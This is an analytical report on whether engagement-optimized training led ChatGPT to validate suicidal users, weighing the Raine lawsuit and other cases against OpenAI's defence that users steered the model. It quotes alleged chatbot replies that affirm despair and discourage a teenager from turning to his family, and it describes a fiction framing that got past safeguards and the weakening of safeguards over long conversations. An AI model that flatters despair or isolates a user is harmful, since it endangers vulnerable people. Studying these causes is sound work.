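# Engagement-optimized training and chatbot validation of suicidal thinking

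## How chatbots learn from users' reactions, and what is in dispute

Engagement-optimized training means training a chatbot, or choosing which version of it to launch, partly by how much users like it or how often they return. Companies have a commercial reason to do this, and much of the time it probably does users no harm, because people tend to like answers that help them. It can cause harm when users like answers that don't help them. Some people with suicidal thoughts have confided in chatbots, including ChatGPT, and some of them received replies that agreed with their despair or presented the chatbot as the only one who understood. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Several bereaved families have sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, blaming the way it designed and trained the product, but OpenAI denies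 that it is to blame.

In this dispute, "sycophancy" is the technical term for a model's tendency to put agreeing with or pleasing the user ahead of the truth or the user's interests. The way companies make chatbots helps explain how one could acquire this tendency.

### From raw text to a finished chatbot

A chatbot runs on a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters) that computes which word is likely to come next. Developers first set these parameters through pre-training. They have the model assign probabilities to each next word in an enormous amount of text, and adjust the parameters to make the actual next word more probable. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it isn't yet an assistant and may follow a question with an answer or, just as easily, with more questions. The text it was trained on includes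 consoling letters, medical textbooks and bleak forum posts.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank description, for a developer, of the later stages of training. It appeared days after the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that had made the model too sycophantic. The first stage after pre-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which OpenAI trains the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, so that it learns to answer in the same way. The next is reinforcement learning, which doesn't require anyone to write the right answer. The model writes its own responses to a prompt, the company's system rates them by criteria that someone has to choose, and an algorithm changes the parameters so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

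Such a rating is a reward signal, and OpenAI combines several of them. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules for model behavior (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The company stresses that the relative weighting of the signals shapes the behavior that comes out at the end. It gives no formula, but the simplest version would be a weighted sum:

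R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here each r is an answer's score on one signal, and each w is the weight the developer puts on that signal. As an invented example, suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for approval. With a weight of 0.8 on quality and 0.2 on approval, the frank answer has the higher total, 0.80 to 0.58. With equal weights, the flattering answer does, 0.70 to 0.65. A developer can therefore make a model more sycophantic without meaning to, by adding a signal that reduces the others' share of the total.

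A chatbot uses the same parameters to produce every answer, so a tendency to agree that it learned from chats about cover letters could also appear in a chat about suicide. It might not, because developers train separately for dangerous topics. OpenAI told the press that ChatGPT's training includes directing people to crisis hotlines, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’*. Much of the dispute depends on how far habits carry over from harmless conversations to desperate ones, which only experiments can settle.

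OpenAI reviews each candidate model before launch. Staff run it on fixed sets of test questions, and internal experts chat with it at length to get a feel for its behavior, in sessions they call "vibe checks". Safety tests include questions about suicide and health, though in the spring of 2025 the tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. If the candidate passes, the company runs an A/B test, in which it gives different versions to randomly chosen users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their preferences between two answers shown side by side, and their usage patterns. The results help decide which version the public gets, but the test itself doesn't train the model.

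### Three routes from users to the model

People who say that a company "optimized for engagement" may have any of three quite different procedures in mind.

The most direct method uses approval as a reward. The developer turns thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks into an approval signal and adds it to the other reward signals, so users' reactions influence how the model's parameters change during training. OpenAI has confirmed doing this for the update it withdrew, and has acknowledged that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers. A click records only a user's reaction to an answer at that moment. Someone in despair who feels understood at two in the morning may well click thumbs-up, but the click doesn't show how they are the next day. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published a few months after the withdrawal, OpenAI conceded roughly this point in general terms and promised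 better measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether a user liked an answer in the moment.

Retention, the share of users who return over a given period, can shape a chatbot even if it isn't used in training. A developer can build several versions, test them on users and launch the one that brings the most people back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the company hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023, and that by April 2025 the rate of daily and weekly return had become an important measure. Four employees told them that the version OpenAI launched that month and then withdrew had done well on this measure. OpenAI itself refers more vaguely to usage patterns and positive signals from users.

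A high return rate can be interpreted in more than one way. OpenAI says that its goal isn't to hold people's attention, and that it tracks whether they return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. That may be true for most users, but the rate also rises when people come to depend on the product, and no one can tell usefulness from dependence by the rate alone. GPT-4o also went through five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year. If a company even slightly favors the version that brings users back more often at each update, the effects could add up.

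The third route is rapport training, which makes a model warmer, more personal or more like a friend. Developers choose a style and write examples in it or reward it, without necessarily using data on clicks or return visits. At OpenAI, a team called Model Behavior looks after ChatGPT's tone. Over the years it helped turn what Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as a prudent robot into "a warm, empathetic friend." Users' reactions influence the style later, often through complaints. Arshad (2025) noted in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* that users objected to GPT-5's lack of warmth when it replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. OpenAI later began letting customers pick a personality, with "friendly" among the options. Users objected again when the company prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, although only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still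 used it every day, according to company figures reported by Fortune (2026).

Warmth and sycophancy are separate traits. A warm friend can tell someone that they are wrong, and an assistant can agree with everything without being warm. Whether training a chatbot to be warm also tends to make it sycophantic has to be tested experimentally.

These procedures overlap in practice, since a warm answer may get more thumbs-up clicks and a pleasing version of the model may draw more return visits. But evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Proof that OpenAI trained on thumbs-up clicks, for example, would not show that it trained on retention. The remedies also differ. A company that stops training on users' approval can still use return rates to decide which versions to launch, and a company that changes how it chooses launches still has a model that sounds like a confidant.

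### The Raine case

The most discussed case in this dispute is that of Adam Raine, a high school student in California. According to the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), which his parents filed, he began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork, and by late fall was writing to it about his feelings. His parents date his first mention of suicide to the last months of 2024 and quote an exchange from December. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say the conversations about suicide began in March 2025. The difference matters because OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o and released a new version in late March, so the date affects which version of the model produced which reply.

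Raine died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. On 24 April, OpenAI began rolling out the update that it later withdrew. Raine had used earlier versions, so the update can't have produced anything he read, but it is evidence about how the company trained and chose its models.

On 26 August 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. They alleged, among other things, that the company designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency. OpenAI filed its response on 25 November. The same day, its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said that the complaint quoted selective portions of the chats, which needed more context, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. By mid-December the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

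In early 2026 a California court joined the suit with other claims in a single proceeding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces the papers, and five of the eight cases that the motion discusses involve a death. The court decided only where the cases will proceed, not whether the allegations are true. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reported that eight state attorneys general brought their own suits against the company on 14 October 2026.

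### Validating a feeling, affirming despair

When someone says that life hurts too much, a listener can validate the feeling or affirm the despair, and the two responses sound alike. Validating the feeling means acknowledging that the person's pain is real and understandable. Crisis counselors do this, and a helper who didn't would seem cold or judgmental. Affirming despair means agreeing when the person concludes from that pain that life is hopeless or that suicide is reasonable.

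The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* has examples of both validating a feeling and endorsing the conclusion that comes with it, though the plaintiffs chose them. In December 2024, after Raine had written about his anxiety and about suicide, the chatbot replied in part that there is "absolutely no shame in feeling the way you do," which a counselor could also have said. When he shared the feeling that life is meaningless, the chatbot endorsed the conclusion along with the feeling, replying, as his parents quote it, that this "mindset makes sense in its own dark way."

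Even so, a single sentence is weak evidence. The same complaint includes another conversation on this theme, in which the chatbot named some philosophies that deny life a meaning, mentioned that people can still choose how to live, and asked Raine what still mattered to him. He answered that he lived for his family. The remark about a dark mindset looks damning on its own, but it would look somewhat different if a question like that had followed it. This is one reason OpenAI's objection to selective quotation deserves consideration, and why it can't be accepted or dismissed without the full transcripts.

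Validation is only a first step for a human professional. Fortune (2025) quoted Ateev Mehrotra, a physician at Brown University, who said that doctors have a responsibility to intervene when they think someone is at high risk of suicide, and that society even allows them to put a hold on a patient's civil liberties. He said chatbots have no such responsibility. Chatbots also learn from signals such as thumbs-up clicks, which don't show whether a user felt heard or felt confirmed in the wish to die.

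The two behaviors that need explaining are affirming despair and discouraging outside help, which means steering a user away from family, friends or professionals. When Raine said that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied, according to the complaint, that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see," whereas ChatGPT had seen everything and was still there. Replies like this could deepen emotional reliance, which means depending on a chatbot for support in a way that harms other relationships or daily life.

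Affirming despair and discouraging outside help may have different causes. Sycophancy is a plausible cause of the first, since affirming despair is a form of agreement. But chatbots often discourage outside help by contradicting the user, as when Raine said that he felt close to his brother and ChatGPT's reply undercut it. Any explanation also has to account for ChatGPT's mixed behavior. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it periodically suggested a crisis hotline to Raine but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended.

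### What caused the words, and what caused the death

Public argument about the case tends to confuse the question of why the chatbot produced the words it did with the question of why Adam Raine died.

Explaining why a chatbot validates suicidal thinking takes different evidence from establishing whether it caused a death. Researchers can study the chatbot's words by experiment. They can train two copies of a model differently and give both the same messages, or give one model the messages of different users, and repeat this as often as they like. Nobody can rerun a person's life without the chatbot, so judgments about the cause of a death rely on the person's history and circumstances, expert opinion and, in court, the legal rules on causation. In its filing, OpenAI said that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and pointed to risk factors that went back years, as reported in Bloomberg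 Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). That could be entirely right without explaining why a chatbot would tell a boy that his despair made sense.

Even if training on users' approval fully explains the chatbot's replies, it would not follow that the replies caused the teenager's death, since he might have died without them. The replies could also have harmed him even if his own persistence had led the chatbot to every word. OpenAI's filing, quoted by Thubron in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, also attributes the harm to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. This is where it is easiest to confuse what caused the replies with what caused the death, because a user's conduct can be part of both a legal defense about a death and a technical explanation of a model's output.

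Research on how chatbots affect people in general doesn't supply the missing evidence either. A study of ChatGPT use by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found that people who used it for longer each day, or who saw it as a friend, tended to have worse outcomes. The researchers described these links as correlations and did not claim a cause. People who are already lonely or unwell may use ChatGPT more.

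This section is mainly about why the chatbot replied as it did, and it discusses the causes of the death only where they are relevant to that question. There are three competing explanations, which can be combined. The engagement explanation is that developers rewarded approval, launched the versions that brought users back and trained for warmth, which produced models that tend to confirm whatever a user feels, including despair. The user-steering explanation is that the user's own words, framing and persistence drew out replies that the model would not otherwise have given. The third explanation is that a model might give the same replies without an engagement target or a manipulative user, because it has learned from human text to match the tone of a conversation and because its safeguards may fail in long conversations, as OpenAI acknowledged to the Los Angeles Times.

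## The case that training for engagement produced the behavior

According to the engagement explanation, ChatGPT agreed with suicidal users because OpenAI had trained it to behave that way. The Raine family argues this in the *First Amended Complaint*, which their law firm, Edelson PC, drafted in October 2025. They call their son's death "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of how OpenAI designed GPT-4o. They object in particular to its memory for personal details, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, push to keep conversations going, and constant availability.

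Other plaintiffs make much the same case. Tech Justice Law Project, which sues over harms from technology, and the Social Media Victims Law Center represent many of them. Their petition to bring eight lawsuits together, published with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), repeats the Raines' list of features almost word for word. Because the eight lawsuits share this paragraph, they are not independent evidence of how OpenAI trained its model. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against technology designed to capture attention, holds the same view as the plaintiffs.

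The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 also make this argument. Arizona's complaint calls ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic" and alleges that OpenAI designed it to maximize the time people spend on it, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach described it as a platform trained to gain the user's trust, according to KSCJ's *Iowa joins other states with a lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

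### The chain of causes

The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI did all this deliberately, but a company could produce the same result by accident, so their explanation of the chatbot's words doesn't require intent. The explanation rests on five claims: people reward agreement, training on those rewards makes agreement a general habit, the habit carries over into talk of suicide, the company launches the versions that keep people talking, and a warm chatbot with a memory draws users away from other confidants.

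The first step in the argument is that users reward agreement, and OpenAI has conceded that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. The Raines also quote its admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous," but that admission concerns an update launched after their son's death. This step would fail if suicidal users rated answers that questioned their despair as highly as answers that validated it. Researchers can test that with volunteers, but only OpenAI has the ratings from its actual users.

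Training for approval would also make the model agree habitually, since it uses the same parameters for every answer. Kris Mayes, Arizona's attorney general, called the result a "trained tendency toward agreement" in a press release that appears in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026).

The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege in a lawsuit that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her medication and praised her for refusing a blood test, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. If that is true, the model also endorsed a dangerous decision unrelated to suicide, which suggests the habit could be general. The argument that training produced the behavior fails, though, if OpenAI gave approval little or no weight in the versions that Raine and Wan used. The company's confirmation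 that it trained on clicks concerns the withdrawn update.

Separate safety training for dangerous topics might stop the habit when a user starts talking about suicide, but the three routes from users to the model don't show whether it does. Mayes alleges that the habit "overwhelms existing safety guardrails." In support, the Raines point out that ChatGPT refused to draw a famous person for their son, and that it refuses to print the full text of a copyrighted book, yet they say it never ended a conversation with him about self-harm. This is good evidence that OpenAI knew how to train a firm refusal, but not that rewards for approval weakened the safeguards on suicide. The two kinds of refusal also aren't really alike, because ending a conversation about self-harm could leave someone alone in a crisis.

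The Raines also cite test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100 percent when each test was a single question but only 73.5 percent when it was a conversation of several turns. The Raines accuse OpenAI of designing a product for long conversations and testing it on short ones. That may well be fair, but safeguards could weaken over a long conversation whatever the model had been rewarded for, so the figures fit other explanations equally well. A clearer test would be whether a model that agrees with users about nearly everything else also affirms despair. If it reliably declined to, this step in the argument would fail.

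OpenAI considers retention when it decides what to launch. The plaintiffs' best support for this comes from outside their complaint, from employees who told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the April 2025 version had done well on return visits. The complaint contains more about speed. The plaintiffs allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. A rushed launch could explain why OpenAI missed the model's tendency to agree with users, but not why the model had that tendency.

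The Raines also tend to treat retention and session length as one thing. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to maximize session length, citing its tendency to end replies with an offer to keep talking. But their son was a subscriber who paid the same fee whether he sent ten messages a day or six hundred, while every reply used more of the company's computing power. OpenAI had a clear commercial reason for wanting him to renew each month, but a less obvious one for wanting him there four hours a night, unless long sessions also make people more likely to renew. Launch records could disprove this part of the causal argument by showing either that OpenAI chose its versions on other grounds or that the versions with the best return rates were no more agreeable than the rest.

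Rapport training explains the chatbot's warmth but not its memory, a product feature that involves no training on users' reactions. OpenAI turned memory on by default, and Adam Raine left it on. His parents allege that it stored his values, beliefs and tastes, that it recorded his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline," and that by March 2025 he was spending 3.7 hours a day on the product. Florida made a similar claim when it sued in June 2026, arguing that OpenAI built the chatbot to act as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner" to increase engagement and subscriptions (Shanley, *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*). But a teenager who has already begun to withdraw from people may spend more time with any chatbot, warm or not. The claim would be much weaker if a less warm model without memory displaced friends and family just as often.

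An argument that depends on five uncertain claims is weaker than it sounds when told as a story. If each claim had, for illustration, an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. But the plaintiffs need only three of the claims to explain why a chatbot affirmed despair: that people reward agreement, that training makes chatbots agree habitually, and that they still do so when users talk about suicide. On the same assumption, the chance that all three are true is 0.8³, or about 51 percent. The other two claims, about launches and warmth, do more to explain why people came to depend on the product.

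### What OpenAI's written rules told the model

In the amended complaint, the Raines also allege that OpenAI twice removed protections against suicide from its published rules for ChatGPT, known since May 2024 as the Model Spec, to keep users engaged. They date the removals to 8 May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, and 12 February 2025, two months before their son's death. According to *News Alert* (2025), the plaintiffs' summary for the press, this turns a case about reckless indifference into one about intentional misconduct. The charge can be partly checked because the rules are public. The complaint reproduces the disputed passages, which support the charge only in part.

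The Raines say that, starting in 2022, OpenAI's rules required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide. The passage they quote is narrower. It required ChatGPT to refuse requests for "content that promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm." That clearly covers a request for a story that glorifies suicide, but less clearly covers a boy saying he wants to die.

In the May 2024 version, OpenAI wrote that, on mental health, the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation." The charge that OpenAI put engagement first rests largely on this line. But the same passage also told the model to give people crisis resources and encourage them to seek support. The Raines quote the whole passage in the body of their complaint but omit the part about support from their opening summary. They are also inconsistent about refusals, alleging in one paragraph that the new rules eliminated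 the duty to refuse and in another that the rules required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests. Both can be true if OpenAI began to allow conversation about suicide while still forbidding instructions for it, but that is a much milder change than the one the Raines allege.

The February 2025 version gives the Raines stronger support. Its list of disallowed content doesn't include self-harm, which appears under "Take extra care in risky situations," with an instruction to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm." The Raines reasonably object that "imminent" leaves out a danger that builds over months. It is less clear whether OpenAI removed anything that February, because the passages the Raines reproduce for this charge don't include a list from May 2024 that had self-harm on it. They also acknowledge that the February rules still contained the words "must not encourage or enable self-harm."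 The press summary omits this and describes the ban on encouragement as downgraded.

Their most interesting charge is that the February rules gave ChatGPT a three-step routine for suicidal users: acknowledge the emotion, reassure, and continue the engagement. The first and third steps appear almost verbatim in the rules, where OpenAI told the model to begin by "acknowledging the user's feelings" and never to change or quit the conversation. The rules offer less support for the reassurance step, because OpenAI warned against "unrealistic reassurances" and "normalizing harmful behavior." It also told the model to gently encourage people, when appropriate, to consider seeking more support. Read as a whole, the passage required the model to validate feelings without affirming despair.

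As an example of the behavior, the Raines cite an April 2025 reply in which ChatGPT told their son that he didn't owe anyone his survival. If they quote it correctly, the reply broke OpenAI's rule against normalizing harmful behavior, so the model can't have learned to reply this way from that rule alone.

The plaintiffs could make a better argument by combining the rules with the rewards. A reply that acknowledges a user's pain and keeps talking satisfies much of the rule and probably pleases him too. Urging him to tell his parents satisfies the rest of the rule but may well annoy him. If OpenAI rewarded both compliance and approval, training would tend to strengthen the first kind of reply at the expense of the second. Whether this happened depends on how OpenAI graded compliance and how much approval counted, neither of which the published rules cover.

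The Raines' last piece of evidence on the rules is timing. They report that their son went from a few dozen chats a day in January to about 300 a day in April, and that the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6 to 17 percent. They attribute the increase to the February change. I put little weight on this, partly because a teenager whose condition was getting worse would probably write more, and more about self-harm, under any rules.

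A model trained on a new rule also doesn't reach users on the day OpenAI publishes the rule, and OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in late March. The complaint's figures are hard to reconcile. Seventeen percent of 300 daily chats is about 51 a day, but the Raines say elsewhere that OpenAI's moderation system was flagging just over 20 of the messages a week by April. Either the system missed most of them or the two counts measure different things. The Raines also count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT and 213 by their son, but such a count includes every reply that urged him to call a suicide hotline.

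### Where the lawsuits stand

A complaint sets out what the plaintiffs intend to prove, and no court has yet found these allegations to be true. The Raines say in their opening lines, as plaintiffs usually do, that they allege their own acts and experiences from personal knowledge and everything else "upon information and belief," which means that they believe it but did not witness it. All their allegations about how OpenAI trained GPT-4o fall in the second group. Even an early ruling in their favor might not establish that the allegations are true, because at that stage a judge generally asks only whether they would support a legal claim if they were.

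The main proceeding is in San Francisco. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition to coordinate, which OpenAI had supported and the Raines had opposed. His order covers twelve cases and paused them all until a trial judge took over. During the pause, neither side could file motions over the exchange of documents or challenge the other's pleadings. The petitioners, including the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, told the court that the eight cases in their petition involve the same product "and even version." That is doubtful as a claim about training, because OpenAI updated GPT-4o repeatedly under the same name.

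In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three further suits, one of them over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His family alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). The allegation that ChatGPT did this unprompted would counter OpenAI's defense that users steer the chatbot. His father said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. That suggests a fixation, but it doesn't show who introduced the subject.

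As far as public reporting shows, by early December 2026 the San Francisco proceeding had produced no ruling on whether the complaints are legally sufficient, no trial date and no internal OpenAI document about training. Federal judges have ruled on other questions in related cases. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reported that in April Chief Judge Richard Seeborg let a suit over a murder and suicide go ahead alongside a similar one in state court. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reported that on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep most of the chat material secret in the suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Her order makes public messages between a user and the chatbot but does not reveal how OpenAI trained it.

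The eight states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each sued in its own courts, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). They want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT treats young users (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). Because these are largely claims about misleading consumers, a state could win without proving that rewarding the model for users' approval made it affirm anyone's despair. Some of the evidence may also be out of date, since the allegations may all concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to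 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

### What outsiders have not seen

The main weakness of the engagement explanation is that its supporters haven't seen the reward signals. They have the chats, the published rules, OpenAI's public statements and some employees' recollections. They reasonably infer from these what OpenAI rewarded, but several training histories could have produced the same chats.

Investigators may get some of the missing records before a jury does. On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena for documents. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the states asked how OpenAI keeps users engaged and how it deals with sycophancy. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, from the lawyer's newsletter The Innovation Attorney, reports that they also asked about retention mechanisms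 and model specifications. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

The most useful records would show how much weight OpenAI gave each reward signal when training the versions of GPT-4o that Adam Raine used between September 2024 and April 2025, and which test results led it to launch them. If user approval substantially influenced the training of those versions, and OpenAI chose the more agreeable candidate models because people came back to them, the plaintiffs' account would be hard to dispute. If OpenAI added user approval as a reward signal only in the update released after his death, the plaintiffs would need a different explanation for the replies he received.

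## The case that users steered the chatbot there

The user-steering explanation starts with Adam Raine's own messages, which make up a good part of the transcripts. Someone who writes about death for months, turns down offers of help and disguises his reasons for asking may get replies that the same model would almost never give anyone else. If so, the transcripts record one unusual conversation and are weak evidence of what OpenAI rewarded in training.

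### OpenAI's answer in court

OpenAI made this argument in a court filing in San Francisco on 25 November 2025. According to the fullest press account, *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, the company attributed the harm "in whole or in part" to Adam Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT." It cited terms of use that forbid people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and forbid anyone from using it for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also blamed Raine's failure to heed warnings and other people's failure to respond to his obvious distress. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* noted that the filing wasn't yet on the court's website, so the first public accounts of it relied on the passages reporters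 chose to quote.

According to Carrier Management, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times," and that he had reported suicidal thoughts beginning several years before he used it. According to the filing, he had also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly asked people he trusted for help and that they had ignored him.

His earlier suicidal thoughts may help explain why he died, but they don't explain ChatGPT's responses. The family's complaint supports OpenAI's claim that he had such thoughts, since it quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

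The terms of use bear on legal fault, but a user's breach of them doesn't itself change what the model generates. Whether the breach helps OpenAI in court may depend on what the company should have expected of its users. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) lists a provider's duty to identify likely misuse among the core issues in such cases. OpenAI also invoked Section 230, a federal law that has largely shielded online platforms from liability for the content they carry. That defense could succeed even if OpenAI's training caused the chatbot's responses.

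Two of OpenAI's points do concern the words: the referrals to help and the ways Raine got around the safeguards.

The referrals are evidence that safety training was working at least some of the time. His father saw helpline messages "again and again" when he read the chats, according to the Oman Observer. The exact number of referrals is uncertain. The Washington Post found 74 warnings against suicide in account data from the family's lawyers, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT Right Before Ending His Own*. OpenAI may have reached its higher figure by including suggestions to talk to someone he trusted.

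But in the amended complaint, Edelson PC describes a series of messages in which Raine announced that he was about to kill himself. It says ChatGPT answered each one with a gentle suggestion to seek help, then continued the conversation rather than refusing to. Continuing may well be right with someone in crisis, but a reply can give a hotline number and still affirm despair in the next sentence. OpenAI's count of referrals doesn't separate those replies from better ones. The family also says that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm. If there were exactly 100 referrals, each answering a different flagged message, about 73 percent of the flagged messages got none. The real share could be quite different, because several flagged messages may belong to one exchange. These figures also don't show whether referrals lead people to get help.

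The Raines agree that their son got past warnings by giving harmless-sounding reasons for his questions, including that he was writing fiction, but they dispute who came up with that excuse. In an exchange they date to March 2025, ChatGPT raised the possibility that he was asking as a writer and offered to help on that basis, adding that it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. He asked a further question, received crisis resources, said he was writing fiction, and got an answer. OpenAI can fairly call that last step circumvention, and the family can as fairly reply that ChatGPT had suggested the excuse. The sealed transcripts might show that he had used it before this exchange, which would help OpenAI.

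The Raines also allege that OpenAI's rules required the model to "assume best intentions" and forbade it to ask users what they intended. The reply they quote comes close to asking that, so it fits poorly with the alleged ban. The alleged instruction to assume best intentions matters more, because if OpenAI gave it, the model's acceptance of a thin excuse was partly the company's choice.

Even by OpenAI's account, the excuse that his questions were for fiction explains only why ChatGPT gave him information, not why it affirmed despair or discouraged him from turning to his family. Many of those replies answered things he said plainly about himself. He had no safeguard to get around when he wrote that life was meaningless. The claim that he steered ChatGPT into those replies therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on deception.

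### How a conversation shapes the next reply

That argument comes from the way language models work. They base each prediction of the next word on all the text they have been given. For ChatGPT, that text includes OpenAI's standing instructions, any details saved in memory, and the conversation so far, with the chatbot's own earlier replies. If c stands for all of it, the probability of a reply made up of the words w₁ to wₙ is:

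P(reply | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Because c appears in every factor, a change early in the conversation can alter the probability of every word that follows.

Suppose two people ask the same chatbot, in the same words, "Is my old bicycle worth repairing?" One has spent half an hour describing summer rides with her sister. The other has been complaining that the chain keeps breaking, the shop overcharges him and he never goes anywhere anyway. The chatbot will probably tell her that a repair sounds worthwhile and tell him that it may be time to let the bicycle go. As an invented example, it might recommend the repair 80 percent of the time after her conversation and 30 percent after his. Neither of them tricked it or asked for a particular answer. Once it has told him to give up the bicycle, that advice becomes part of c.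 If he then asks whether to leave his cycling club too, the chatbot is more likely to say yes.

Framing a request as fiction has a similar effect. If he had been writing a comic story about a cursed bicycle, the chatbot might have told him to throw it into the sea, because a good reply would have to suit the plot.

This could apply to Raine. By his parents' account, he brought up suicide first, after weeks in which his tone "grew darker and more introspective." A chatbot is more likely to continue a conversation like that with a somber, intimate reply than with a brisk, practical one. His objections also affected its replies. On 4 April, after he had hurt himself, ChatGPT gave him first-aid advice. According to the complaint, when he played down the injury, it turned to his depression and did not insist on emergency help. OpenAI wrote in August 2025, in a post that the family quotes, that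 in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade."

Context can also produce replies that go against what the user wants. In late March, Raine wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to, and proposed to make their chat "the first place where someone actually sees you." He was hardly steering it towards secrecy, but he had told it a few days earlier that his mother hadn't noticed something he had hoped she would see, and he had just described a difficult talk with her. A model continuing a conversation about a boy who feels unseen might well produce that line. Context could then still explain the reply, but "misuse" is a poor word for what he did.

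The user doesn't always set the direction, either. The parents of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old, say he had used ChatGPT for nearly three years for homework, cameras and hiking routes. In January 2026 he decided to read Marcus Aurelius and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. Over the next three months, they allege, it led him on to Nietzsche and nihilism, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). He raised the subject of philosophy himself, so the word "unprompted" in IT-Online's summary of the suit is too strong. But his question about Stoicism wasn't a request for nihilism, and without the transcripts one can't tell whether he or ChatGPT took each further step towards it.

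The main problem with the steering explanation is that developers influence how strongly a model responds to context. A second chatbot, trained to ask what a repair would cost before giving an opinion, might recommend the repair 60 percent of the time after the cheerful conversation and 50 percent after the gloomy one. The users' moods would then change how often it recommends the repair by 10 percentage points, compared with 50 for the first chatbot, even though the users typed the same words to both.

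OpenAI made one such choice when it turned memory on. Details from one chat could then carry over into the next, so a despairing user could begin a new conversation with some of the old one already in context. In February 2026 OpenAI said it was developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, to find risks and improve ChatGPT's replies. That work makes sense only if the company believes it can reduce the effect of a long, dark conversation.

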